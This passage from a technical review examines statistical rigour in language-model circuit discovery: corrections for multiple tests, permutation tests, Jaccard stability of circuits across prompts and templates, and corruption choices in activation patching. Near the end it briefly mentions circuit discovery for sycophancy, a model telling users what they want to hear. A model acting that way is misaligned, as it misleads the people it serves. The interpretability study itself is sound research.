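- **Holm** compares the smallest p-value with α/m, the next with α/(m − 1), and the i-th with α/(m − i + 1). It stops at the first failure. It also controls the FWER, and it never finds fewer results than Bonferroni.
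- **Benjamini–Hochberg** (BH) finds the largest k for which p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kq/m and counts the k smallest p-values as significant. It keeps the FDR at or below q, under conditions discussed below.
- **Benjamini–Yekutieli** (BY) works like BH but uses the stricter cut-off kq/(m·c), where c = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. It controls the FDR however the tests depend on each other.

The table applies Bonferroni and BH to ten invented p-values, with α and q both at 0.05.

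| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Passes | BH cut-off | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | yes | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.005 | yes | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.0055 | 0.005 | no | 0.015 | yes |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.005 | no | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.027 | 0.005 | no | 0.025 | yes |
| 6 | 0.029 | 0.005 | no | 0.030 | yes |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.005 | no | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.005 | no | 0.040 | no |
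| 9 | 0.38 | 0.005 | no | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.005 | no | 0.050 | no |

Seven of the edges would be significant without correction. Bonferroni and BY each keep two, Holm keeps three because its third cut-off is 0.05/8 = 0.00625, and BH keeps six. BH keeps the fifth edge even though it misses its own cut-off, because the sixth edge meets its cut-off and BH keeps every edge ranked above it.

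### The price of correcting

For GPT-2 small, the Bonferroni cut-off is 0.05/32,491, or about 0.0000015. This is less prohibitive than it looks because p-values shrink quickly as the t statistic grows. The table shows the t required for a two-sided test with many prompts. The last column shows how many more prompts the same edge would need to reach that t, given that t grows with the square root of the number of prompts.

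| Number of tests | Bonferroni cut-off | t needed | Prompts, relative to one test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.96 | 1 |
| 325 (1% of edges) | 0.00015 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| 32,491 (all edges) | 0.0000015 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| 487,365 (all edges at 15 token positions) | 0.0000001 | 5.3 | 7.4 |

With only 100 prompts, the t distribution has heavier tails, so an edge needs a t of about 5.1 to pass the test for all edges. An edge with a coefficient of variation of 1 has a t of 10 and passes easily, while one with a coefficient of 2 has a t of 5 and narrowly fails.

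The correction reduces the chance of detection much more for weak edges. The edge in the first section that lowers the logit difference by 0.06, with a standard deviation of 0.30, had about a 52% chance of detection with 100 prompts. After Bonferroni, that chance falls below 1%, and reaching 80% takes about 800 prompts instead of nearly 200. Showing that the edge's effect is larger than 1% of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs would take about 2,900 prompts instead of about 400. Exact patching of every edge on 2,900 prompts would require 94 million forward passes.

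The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) cut-off rises with the number of edges that pass. If 2,000 of 32,491 edges pass, the cut-off is 2,000 × 0.05/32,491, or about 0.003, which is 2,000 times the Bonferroni cut-off. If only one edge passes, the two cut-offs are the same.

Neither correction ensures a small circuit, however. With enough prompts, nearly every edge will remain significant after either one unless the null hypothesis sets a minimum effect size.

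The smallest p-value a permutation test can give with B permutations is 1/(B + 1), so getting below the Bonferroni cut-off takes about 650,000 permutations. The number of prompts also matters. A test that randomly flips the signs of the scores has only 2ⁿ possible patterns for n prompts, so a two-sided version needs at least 21 prompts to get below the cut-off. Sign flips reuse stored scores, so a graphics card could do 650,000 of them for every edge in seconds. But that many permutations becomes a serious obstacle when each one requires running the model again.

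### Comparing every score with the largest one

The max-statistic permutation test controls the FWER with far fewer permutations. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* uses it to find attention heads that help a model continue a three-token pattern in which the third token repeats the first or the second. The paper takes the test from *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025). The test has four steps.

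1. For each prompt pair, toss a coin to decide whether to reverse the sign of the patching scores.
2. Recompute the average score of every head and record only the largest.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times.
4. Take the 95th percentile of the 5,000 recorded values as the threshold. A head is significant if its real average exceeds it.

If no head has an effect and the scores are symmetric around zero, the flipped data are as likely as the real data. A false positive can occur only if the largest average exceeds the threshold, which happens about 5% of the time. The test needs only the 95th percentile of one distribution, so a few thousand permutations are enough whether there are 200 components or 32,491. In Gemma 2-2B, which has 208 heads, 29 heads were significant across the two rules when the prompt contained ten examples.

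Researchers applying this test to edges should compare t statistics instead of the raw averages used in the paper. With raw averages, a few strong or variable components set the threshold for all the others. The paper's strongest head at one stage, head 0 in layer 14, has an average score of 9.0 over at most 200 prompt pairs. After random sign flips, that head's average has a standard deviation of at least 9.0/√200 = 0.64, which puts the threshold at about 1.05 or higher. A weaker head that scored exactly 0.9 on every pair would fail despite its perfect consistency. Dividing each average by its standard error, recomputed after every flip, gives a t statistic and removes this problem. Using the absolute values of the t statistics would also let the test find edges that work against the answer.

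### Dependence between edges

Edge scores from the same model are not independent. In EAP, for example, all edges into one input share a gradient, and all edges out of one node share an activation difference. An unusual prompt that produces a large gradient at the query of head 9.9 therefore affects the scores of every edge into that query.

Bonferroni remains valid when tests are dependent but can be much too strict. GPT-2 small has 445 receiving inputs. In the extreme case where all edges into the same input always had identical t statistics, there would be only 445 distinct tests, and a cut-off of 0.05/445 ≈ 0.0001 would be enough, which is 73 times looser than Bonferroni's. The max-statistic test adjusts for dependence automatically if each coin toss applies to all the scores from a prompt pair, because the flipped data then keep the same relationships between edges.

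Dependence matters more for BH, whose guarantee covers independent tests and some forms of positive dependence. Two edges into the same input can have scores of opposite sign, and a larger gradient then moves those scores in opposite directions, so a researcher can't assume that the condition holds. BY's guarantee holds under any dependence, but BY is stricter. For 32,491 edges, its correction factor c is about 11, so running BY at 5% is the same as running BH at about 0.5%.

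Dependence between tests also affects how to interpret an FDR of 5%. In the extreme case where no edge has an effect and all the tests give identical results, 95% of studies would find nothing, and the other 5% would find every edge significant. The share of discoveries that are false would average 5% across studies, but would be either 0% or 100% in each one. Edge tests are less dependent than this in practice, but their false positives can still cluster. Several significant edges into one head are therefore weaker evidence than the same number spread across the model.

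Dependence between prompts is a more serious problem, because none of these corrections accounts for it. If prompts from shared templates led a researcher to underestimate every standard error by a fifth, an uncorrected 5% test would have a false positive rate of about 12%. At the Bonferroni cut-off, the rate for each edge would be almost 80 times what it should be, and the researcher should expect about four false edges in the model instead of 0.05. The inflation is greater at this cut-off because very small p-values depend on the far tails of the distribution, where a modest error in the standard error matters most.

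### Choosing and testing edges on the same prompts

Testing the highest-ranked edges on the prompts that produced the ranking uses the same data twice. Suppose no edge in GPT-2 small has an effect, and each average score has a standard error of 0.03. The top 1% of edges, 325 in all, would have an average absolute score of 0.087, and all would have p-values below about 0.01. Several would still be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 325 tests, because that correction doesn't account for the 32,166 edges that ranked lower. On new prompts, only about 16 of the 325 would be significant at the 5% level.

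Correcting for all 32,491 edges makes the p-values valid but leaves the effect sizes of the edges that pass inflated. With 100 prompts and a standard error of 0.03, an edge needs a measured average effect of about 0.15 to pass the Bonferroni correction. An edge whose true effect is 0.06 can therefore pass only if the sample overstates its effect by a factor of about 2.5 or more.

It is better to choose the edges on one set of prompts and test them on another. The new prompts give unbiased effect sizes, and the correction has to cover only the chosen edges. For example, a researcher could rank all the edges with EAP-IG and then patch the top 325 exactly on new prompts. Showing that an effect of 0.06 exceeds the 1% minimum would then take about 1,700 prompts, or some 560,000 forward passes instead of 94 million. However, the test would not recover edges that the ranking missed, and new prompts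 from the old templates would still share any peculiarities of those templates.

Bayat Makou and colleagues separate the data this way, using a validation set to choose one ACDC threshold per model and evaluating the resulting circuits on 225 other examples. This keeps the choice of threshold from biasing their evaluation of whole circuits, but it does not test the individual edges.

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, apply the same principle to attention heads. They patched every head in 14 models on prompts such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" and selected the ten heads per model that seemed most specific to moral judgment. To compare prompts, they divided each head's absolute effect by the total for all heads. In 13 of the models, the ten heads' share of the effect on the pairs used for selection was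 1.3 to 2.1 times as large for moral prompts as for control prompts. On new pairs, the ratio between moral prompts and descriptions of things was 1.19. Better controls may explain some of this drop, since the original control prompts also ended in different words.

The new pairs also included judgments about etiquette, prudence, taste and evidence. The ten heads accounted for the same share of the effect for these as for moral judgments, with a ratio of 1.00 and an interval of 0.92 to 1.07. The heads that seemed specific to moral judgments in the original search therefore contribute to judgments in general.

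Choices about the analysis can also amount to extra tests. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports that four heads it had selected by ablation were all among the top 38 of 192 heads on a measure of text copying, which would happen by chance with probability 0.0013. But the p-value depends on the length of the list, and would be 0.28 with the top 15 heads and 0.0006 with the top 31. The paper therefore reruns its permutation test as if the researcher had picked the best result from three measures and three list lengths. This raises the p-value to 0.0133, which is still significant. Circuit researchers make similar choices when they pick an output measure, a replacement value or a circuit size after seeing the results.

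### When most components pass

A correction for multiple tests limits false positives only for the null hypothesis being tested. Liga and colleagues first tested whether each head in Llama-3.2-1B had a larger effect on moral prompts than on control prompts. After they corrected for the number of heads, 442 of the 512 were still significant. Nearly all heads had larger effects on the moral prompts, so the null hypothesis was false for most of them, and testing it was the wrong way to find heads that specialise in morality.

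*The Communication Map of a Transformer* has the same problem with connections between heads, which it scores from the model's weights, without patching. Its coupling score measures the match between the directions one head writes to and the directions a later head reads from. The theoretical null distribution gives the scores expected if these directions were rotated at random. It fits a freshly initialised network well, with about 2% of head pairs scoring significantly above chance. In trained GPT-2, 47% of pairs do, which shows that training aligned many of the heads.

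To select edges, the paper instead uses an empirical null, which it fits to the scores within each of its 33 groups of similar connections. For each of the 28,512 candidate edges it computes

z = (C − group median) / (1.4826 × MAD)

where C is the coupling score and MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a score from the group median. The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation when the scores are normally distributed. The paper then converts each z into a p-value and applies BH at 5% within each type of connection (query, key or value). It keeps 1,051 edges, or 3.7% of the candidates.

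The set of selected edges depends on how the paper estimates the spread of scores. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the strongest edges would inflate the spread by up to a factor of five, and 61% of the selected edges would be lost. Another estimate that resists extreme scores selects 987 edges, including 986 of the original 1,051.

An FDR of 5% has an unusual meaning here because the scores are computed from fixed weights, without prompts, and so have no sampling error. A small p-value means that an edge is exceptionally strong for its group, assuming the ordinary edges in the group follow a normal curve. If their true distribution has a heavier tail, some of the 1,051 selected edges are just the upper end of the ordinary ones. The paper used the selected edges to divide the heads into communities. Disabling one community of 30 heads removed 94.7% of the model's ability to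 copy repeated text, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of heads. This result gives some reassurance about the selection, but it tests a group of heads and doesn't show whether each selected edge matters.

Researchers could fit an empirical null to patching scores in the same way. The test would then identify edges with unusually large effects, but edges with small but real effects would count as part of the null.

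### What published patching studies correct for

Some patching studies correct for every component they test, including the studies of three-token patterns and of moral judgment. Both test attention heads, and their models have hundreds of heads or at most about two thousand, whereas even a small model has tens of thousands of edges. The closest case for edges is the minimality test, in which Shi and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction across the edges of a finished circuit. There seems to be no survey of how many studies make such corrections.

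Other studies apply corrections to tests that don't select the circuit. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) selects a signal between components if removing it lowers an attention weight below a threshold. A language model then writes a description of each signal, and the study tests, at a 5% FDR, whether the description fits contexts where the signal is strong better than it fits random ones. In GPT-2 small, 63% of 13,406 signals had a description that passed, but this is not evidence that 63% of the signals matter to the task. *In-Context Fixation* patches all 128 heads of Pythia-1B and checks its circuit by cross-validation. Its Bonferroni-corrected p-value concerns the layer at which two kinds of prompt begin to differ.

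A researcher can also avoid thousands of tests by testing a set of edges at once. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removes the 20 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores, which reduces faithfulness to below 0.1 in every model it studies. Removing other sets of 20 edges does not cause a comparable drop. Testing the edges as a set needs no correction for 32,491 tests, but it supports a claim only about the 20 edges together, and some of them may contribute nothing. The check for missed nodes by Kramár and colleagues also needs no correction, because its result is the largest p-value among all the nodes it covers.

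The abstract of *Global Information Thresholding for Sufficient and Necessary Circuits* (CVPR 2026) describes a threshold based on a null hypothesis that controls family-wise errors in edge selection. But Papernotes' third-party summary of the paper describes a different kind of threshold. In that account, the researcher chooses how much of the model's behaviour the circuit should retain, such as 95%, and a binary search finds the score threshold that gives the smallest circuit meeting that target. For IOI in GPT-2 small, this takes about 15 evaluations and yields a circuit of roughly 750 edges.

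The summary mentions no p-values or correction for multiple tests. It describes two later steps that add edges from below the threshold, one to make the selection more stable and one to reconnect broken paths. A target for retained behaviour is a sensible way to choose a circuit's size, but it doesn't limit the probability that one of the 750 edges has no effect.

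## How much does the circuit change when the prompts change?

A significance test estimates how much a result depends on which prompts the researcher happened to sample. Researchers can also check this directly by rerunning circuit discovery on other prompts and comparing the two lists of edges.

### Reading a Jaccard index

The usual measure for this comparison is the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with no edge in common. If two circuits have the same size and a Jaccard index of J, the share of each circuit's edges that also appear in the other is

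2J / (1 + J)

An index of 0.56 means that the circuits share about 72% of their edges, and an index of 0.80 means 89%. The index is lower than this percentage because each mismatch adds two edges to the denominator, one from each circuit.

The index expected by chance rises with the size of the circuits. Two random 750-edge circuits in GPT-2 small would share about 17 edges, for an index of 0.01. With 6,000 edges each, the index would be about 0.10.

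Differences in size also limit how high the index can be. If a 10-edge circuit lies inside a 20-edge one, their index is 0.5. For very small circuits, the index changes in large steps. Replacing one edge of a seven-edge circuit lowers it from 1 to 0.75, and two one-edge circuits can only have an index of 0 or 1.

### Resampling and paraphrasing

Méloux and colleagues made the fullest set of measurements. They applied EAP-IG to IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B (a newer, larger model from Meta) and the version of Llama-3.2-1B tuned to follow instructions.

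In GPT-2 small, the coefficient of variation of edge scores across prompts (the standard deviation divided by the average) was about 0.5 for exact patching and above 1 for EAP. If the scores were normally distributed, an edge with a coefficient of 0.5 would have the opposite sign from its average on about 2% of prompts, and one with a coefficient of 1 on about 16%. EAP's gradient-based estimates generally had a smaller standard deviation than exact scores, but their averages were smaller by a larger factor, so they were noisier relative to their size. Averaging over prompts removes much of this noise, but edges with similar averages can still swap places in the ranking.

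Méloux and colleagues then changed the data in three ways and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. They drew 100 bootstrap datasets from the original prompts, generated new datasets with the same kind of program, and replaced the prompts with paraphrases. They did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, and their tables have no result for GPT-2 small on Greater-Than. The table gives the average Jaccard index for each combination.

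| Task and model | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| IOI, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| IOI, Llama (instruction-tuned) | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Greater-Than, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater-Than, Llama (instruction-tuned) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Subject-verb agreement, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
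| Subject-verb agreement, Llama (instruction-tuned) | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Reported average | 0.561 | 0.790 | 0.799 |

GPT-2 small had more stable circuits than the Llama models, and instruction tuning made no consistent difference. GPT-2 small's perfect score on subject-verb agreement is less impressive because that circuit has only one edge. That edge must run straight from the input to the output, since the selection procedure adds edges until it finds a complete path. The other circuits are also small. On the original datasets, EAP-IG circuits had between 6 and 28 edges for most combinations and settings, so replacing a few edges can lower the index a lot.

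Two tasks can also have similar average overlap but differ in how much the overlap varies between pairs of circuits. For Llama under the bootstrap, the average index is about the same for IOI (0.39) and Greater-Than (0.42), but the standard deviation across pairs is 0.33 for IOI and 0.08 for Greater-Than. Most pairs of Greater-Than circuits overlap to a similar, moderate degree, while some pairs of IOI circuits must be nearly identical and others share very little. For GPT-2 small, the values appear to cluster around several levels, which Méloux and colleagues take as a sign that the method switches between a few distinct circuits.

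A circuit can also be stable but reproduce the model's behavior poorly. The Llama circuits for subject-verb agreement had an index of about 0.8 across new datasets, yet their predictions differed from the full model's on roughly three-quarters of the prompts.

### Why does the bootstrap look worse than paraphrasing?

Oddly, reusing the original prompts changes a circuit more than writing new ones does. Méloux and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to the data sample, but their averages are hard to compare.

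The averages cover different combinations because the paraphrase average excludes subject-verb agreement. On the five combinations that all three experiments share, the averages are 0.43 for the bootstrap, 0.75 for new datasets and 0.80 for paraphrases. The gap is wider on these shared combinations, so the difference in coverage cannot explain it.

Repeated prompts alone shouldn't make bootstrap circuits differ more from each other than circuits from new data do. A bootstrap dataset of the same size as the original contains only about 63% of the original prompts, many of them two or more times, but the bootstrap is designed to imitate the variation between new samples. Suppose an edge's effect has a standard deviation of 0.30 across prompts and every dataset has 100 prompts. The averages from two new datasets typically differ by about 0.30 × √(2/100) = 0.042, and so do the averages from two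 bootstrap datasets.

A more likely explanation is that the experiments used different data. For IOI and Greater-Than, Méloux and colleagues took their original datasets from one earlier paper and their prompt generators from others. On IOI, the bootstrap circuits for Llama disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts, compared with 15% for the circuits from new datasets. Bootstrapping did not cause the higher rate, because the circuit from the original dataset disagreed on 65%. The original data appear to be harder for EAP-IG, which may partly explain the low Jaccard index.

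Subject-verb agreement allows a fairer comparison because its prompts all come from one generator. The gap is much smaller, with 0.66 against 0.80 for one Llama model and 0.69 against 0.77 for the other. Even this gap may be due to overlapping prompts. Each prompt is only "The" and a noun, so if the list of nouns is short, two "new" datasets will have many prompts in common.

If paraphrasing changes only the words around the names, places and years, it holds fixed much of what a bootstrap would vary. A clean comparison would bootstrap, regenerate and paraphrase the same dataset, using the same number of prompts each time.

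### A proposed bar of 0.8

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a Jaccard index of 0.8 as the threshold for a stable circuit. They seem to have based it mainly on the averages they found for new datasets and paraphrases, which are close to 0.8. The threshold therefore describes what EAP-IG can achieve on a few simple tasks and does not correspond to any particular error rate.

By that standard, only the one-edge circuit is stable under the bootstrap. Four of the eight combinations reach 0.8 with new datasets, and three of the five reach it with paraphrases.

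The 0.8 threshold is also stricter for small circuits. Two circuits with fewer than nine edges each fall below it if they differ by a single edge, whereas two 750-edge circuits could differ by 83 edges and still pass. Researchers who report the index should therefore also report the circuit sizes and the index that random circuits of those sizes would have.

### Circuits for different templates

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* finds large changes in circuits in its own experiments, which find a separate circuit for every prompt, whereas the paraphrase experiment averages the scores over a dataset. The paper also cites the paraphrase experiment as evidence that rewording can change a circuit dramatically, but an average of 0.799 hardly supports that.

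For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the paper scored the edges on each of 1,000 prompts from a range of templates. It then chose a circuit size large enough for faithfulness to be within 0.2 of 1 on average, and compared every pair of circuits. The templates fell into two groups. Circuits from the same group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups had almost no edges in common. In the same analysis, circuits also depended on the template for IOI and Greater-Than, and in a second small model, Pythia-160M.

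For example, the circuit for the prompt "The senators like to watch television shows and" has 712 edges, and the circuit for "The teachers the parent" has 754. The two circuits share 164 edges, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.126. They would share about 17 by chance.

The paper then ran each prompt with the other's circuit and measured the probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one. On the second prompt, the full model scored 0.120, the prompt's own circuit 0.072, and the first prompt's circuit −0.224. The paper concludes that the first prompt's circuit pushed the model in the wrong direction, but the circuit may have had no effect. A circuit that carries no useful information leaves the output at its value for the corrupted prompt, "The teachers the parents", which calls for the opposite verb form. The paper does not report this value, so this explanation can't be ruled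 out. The second prompt's circuit worked fairly well on the first prompt, scoring 0.257 compared with 0.353 for the full model.

These two prompts also differ in where the altered noun appears. In the second, it is the last word, so the information about number is already at the position where the model predicts the verb. In the first, attention heads have to move that information forward from the start of the sentence. Of the 15 pairs of templates for this task, six end with the altered noun and nine do not, which may be what separates the two groups. It could also explain why a one-edge circuit is enough for GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The workers".

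This also makes the two sets of results easier to reconcile. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, where the templates separate most clearly. They built their circuits from averages over many prompts and kept only the few highest-scoring edges.

### Prompt families

IOI is a better test of how wording affects the circuit, because all its templates require the model to retrieve a name from earlier in the sentence. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) traced a circuit for each prompt that the model answered correctly. The paper is an earlier version of the one on signals between components described above. Its method needs no corrupted prompts. It starts from the components that directly affect the answer and works backwards to find the signals that cause each attention head to attend to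 a particular word.

They built 3,000 prompts from 15 wordings and two name orders. The name the model should predict comes first in one order, as in "Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", and second in the other, as in "John and Mary". They then grouped the circuits by number of shared components.

Franco and colleagues found that circuits grouped differently in the three models they studied. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by name order. In Pythia-160M, which has a similar size and architecture, they grouped mainly by wording. In Gemma-2 2B, neither explained the groups well. The researchers call a group of prompts with similar circuits a prompt family, and represent each family by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others in the family. They argue that researchers should study these families instead of whole tasks.

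The circuits for the two name orders separate most clearly when the comparison includes the exact signal that each edge carries. They separate less clearly when only edges are compared, and less still when only attention heads and MLP layers are compared, because many of these appear in circuits for both orders. Head 9.9, for example, copies the name in both cases but receives different signals. These differences do not establish whether the circuits compute different things.

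Two circuits can also belong to the same family without being alike. Franco and colleagues measured the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the Jaccard index. In GPT-2 small, the average distance between circuits for prompts with the same name order was 96 to 98% of the average over all pairs. Since about half of all pairs have the same order, circuits for prompts with different orders were only about 6% further apart than those for prompts with the same order. For prompts with the same wording, the average distance was 78 to 92% of the overall average in Pythia-160M and 94 to 99% in Gemma-2 2B. Most of the variation between circuits therefore remains after fixing the wording or the order of the names.

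In a later version, Franco and colleagues gave a multilingual model the same task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Its circuits grouped first by template structure and then by language, so reordering the names changed the circuit more than translating the sentence did.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, because circuits depend on the prompt template and the number of possible templates is unlimited. But a model could still use a limited number of circuits across all those templates, and the paper's own subject-verb templates fell into just two groups. The harder problem is that researchers cannot yet tell in advance which group a new template will belong to, so an intervention on a known circuit could fail on a prompt that looks much like the tested ones.

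The paper also examined whether sparse training makes models reuse one circuit across templates. It used small coding models whose training had forced most weights to zero. When the task was to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, circuits for different templates had an average Jaccard index of 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in an ordinary model with similar performance. On the other task, which involves the Python keywords "else" and "elif", the average was 0.39 in both.

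Among the sparse models, cutting the number of nonzero weights from 14.8 million to 0.9 million raised the overlap from 0.31 to 0.34 on the first task and from 0.36 to 0.45 on the second. But the overlap between circuits for different tasks also rose. The sparser models may simply have had fewer components available for any circuit, so the increase is weak evidence that their circuits for the same task had merged.

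### What averaging over templates does

Most studies average each edge's score over prompts from several templates. For an edge whose effect depends on the template, the result can be misleading. Consider two invented edges, tested on 100 prompts from each of 15 templates:

| | Effect in one template | Effect in the other 14 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| General edge | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Specialised edge | 0.30 | 0 | 0.02 |

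Ranking edges by their average effect puts the general edge above the specialised edge, although the specialised edge has ten times the effect of the general edge in the one template that uses it. If a top-k cut-off falls between them, the circuit omits the specialised edge, which 100 of the prompts depend on. Adding templates that do not use the specialised edge lowers its average further. If an edge has effects with opposite signs in different templates, they can cancel completely in the average.

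The test of the specialised edge also depends on what counts as one observation. Suppose the edge's effects vary within each template with a standard deviation of 0.10. Treating the 1,500 prompts as independent gives a t of about 6, which is highly significant. Treating the 15 template averages as the observations gives a t of exactly 1, which is not significant. The edge matters in only one template, where t is 30, but the first result suggests a small effect on IOI sentences in general, and the second suggests that there may be no effect at all.

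A researcher can avoid this by scoring each template separately and testing whether the effect differs between templates. With 15 templates, this requires 15 times as many tests, but an edge as strong as the specialised one would easily remain significant after correction for multiple tests.

Averaging also gives some prompts more weight than others. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* points out that averaging gradient scores amounts to scoring the total behaviour over all prompts. Prompts with a large gap between the clean and corrupted results can therefore dominate the choice of edges. The usual faithfulness measure divides one average by another, so it gives more weight to the same prompts. A circuit could fail on a template with small gaps and still appear faithful.

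Calculating faithfulness for each prompt and then averaging can give unstable results, because the ratio's denominator is close to zero on some prompts. For one subject-verb prompt, faithfulness was within 0.27 of the ideal value with a 31-edge circuit but about 80 away from it with a larger one. The paper found that such extreme values mostly come from the small denominator, and that the difference between the circuit's output and the model's tends to be smaller on these prompts. It therefore recommends averaging the numerator and denominator across prompts before dividing. Doing this separately for each template would keep the denominator stable and also show which templates the circuit fails on.

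### Stability as a property of the model

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) uses changes in the circuit to study the model, rather than treating them as an obstacle to finding the circuit. A model that has learned a general procedure for addition should use much the same edges for short and long numbers. If the edges change with the kind of problem, the model may have learned several narrower procedures, some of which may fail.

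Sun divides a task into subtasks, scores every edge on each one, and calculates Spearman's rank correlation between the scores for two subtasks. The correlation is 1 if both rank the edges in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. This method needs no cut-off because it compares the scores of all edges instead of selecting a circuit. A model's circuit stability is the average correlation over pairs of subtasks. If the task can be divided in several ways, the lowest average is used.

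In the first experiment, Gemma-2 2B added two numbers of one to eight digits each, which gave 64 subtasks, one for each pair of lengths. Linking subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.6 produced about five groups, including problems where the numbers were equally long, where the first was longer and where the second was longer. Gemma was generally more accurate when the longer number came first, in some cases by more than 20%, although a model that had mastered addition should treat both orders alike, since a + b equals b + a.

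The number of groups depends heavily on the cut-off. At 0.4 all 64 subtasks form one group, and most of the separate groups appear between 0.58 and 0.79. There is no baseline for sampling noise. Even two sets of prompts from the same subtask would not have a correlation of 1, especially since rank correlation gives the thousands of edges with almost no effect as much weight as the few that matter. Noise alone is unlikely to sort the subtasks so neatly by length, but it makes a correlation of 0.6 hard to interpret.

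A circuit should sometimes change when the prompts change. Sun also tested phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on logical expressions made of "True", "False" and operators such as "not". If "not" is the only operator, adding parentheses never changes the answer. Yet the model's edge scores differed significantly between expressions with and without parentheses in a permutation test, and adding parentheses reduced its accuracy by 40%. If the expression also contains "and", parentheses can change the answer, so a good model should process the two versions differently. The edge scores again differed, but accuracy held up. A researcher therefore has to know which subtasks should share a procedure before treating a change in the circuit as a fault.

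A third experiment found higher stability when two larger models wrote out their reasoning before answering questions about sport. The five subtasks were random subsets of the questions, so the correlations measured sampling variation, as Sun acknowledges. The significance test is also doubtful if it treated the ten pairs of subsets as independent observations, because each subset appears in four pairs.

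Random subsets would be more useful as a baseline for the other experiments. If two random halves of the same addition subtask had a correlation of 0.95, a correlation of 0.6 between subtasks would be good evidence that the model handles them differently. If the halves had a correlation of only 0.6, the choice of prompts could explain the entire difference.

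## How much does the circuit change with the method?

Besides the clean prompts, a researcher has to choose corrupted prompts, replacement values, an output metric, a scoring method, a way of averaging over prompts and a circuit size. If s stands for one full set of these choices, the average score of edge e is

average score = μₑ(s) + sampling error

where μₑ(s) is the population effect under those settings. More prompts shrink the sampling error but leave μₑ(s) where it is, so two researchers with different settings can disagree even with unlimited data.

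If an edge's true effect differs between two settings, collecting more data makes the disagreement clearer. Suppose the true average effect is −0.06 under one setting and −0.02 under the other, with a standard deviation of 0.30 in both. If two researchers use different settings and each draw 100 prompts, the gap of 0.04 is about one standard error and could easily be noise. With 10,000 prompts each, it is more than nine standard errors.

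### The corrupted prompt

Changing the corrupted prompt can change the task. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the corrupted IOI prompt swaps in a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one, rather than just producing the right name.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested two kinds of corruption on GPT-2 XL, using factual prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". One method added strong Gaussian noise to the subject's token vectors, and the other replaced the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum". They then restored the clean values of several neighbouring MLP layers at once and measured how far the right answer recovered.

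The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with token replacement. Earlier researchers had taken this peak as a sign of where the model recalls facts. It was two to five times as high with noise, depending on how many layers were restored together. This ratio can't be used as a correction factor, because token replacement gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks in another model.

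Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use. On clean IOI prompts, the heads that copy the name put 58% of their attention on the right name. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with the roles reversed, but noise left 26% on one name and 21% on the other. Head 0.10, which helps on clean prompts, seemed to hurt performance under noise. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it's a good reason to prefer token replacement to noise when a suitable replacement exists.

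Researchers who use token replacement still have to decide which word to replace. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they found at most one of the three main name-copying heads. When they corrupted "Mary" and the first "John", they found all three with nearly every technique. The results differ because the two experiments trace different information through the model, not because of sampling error.

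Méloux and colleagues tested nine noise amplitudes from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small. The coefficient of variation of the Jaccard index peaked at an amplitude of about 0.2, so the overlap between two circuits varied most from pair to pair at that amplitude. They conclude that the circuit depends on the strength of the intervention. The peak alone is weak evidence for this, because it describes how much overlap varies at a single amplitude. Comparing circuits found at 0.1 with those found at 0.5 would test the claim directly.

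*CircuitSteer* (2026) separates the effect of the contrast from the effect of sampling more clearly. Its circuits consist of features (learned directions in the model's activations) that are more active on target prompts than on contrasting ones. The paper changed only the contrasting prompts. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), discovery failed completely when the contrasts were Wikipedia or web text, which lacked the targets' multiple-choice format. Randomly re-splitting the original prompts barely changed the steering results, so a chance split cannot explain the failure.

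### The replacement value

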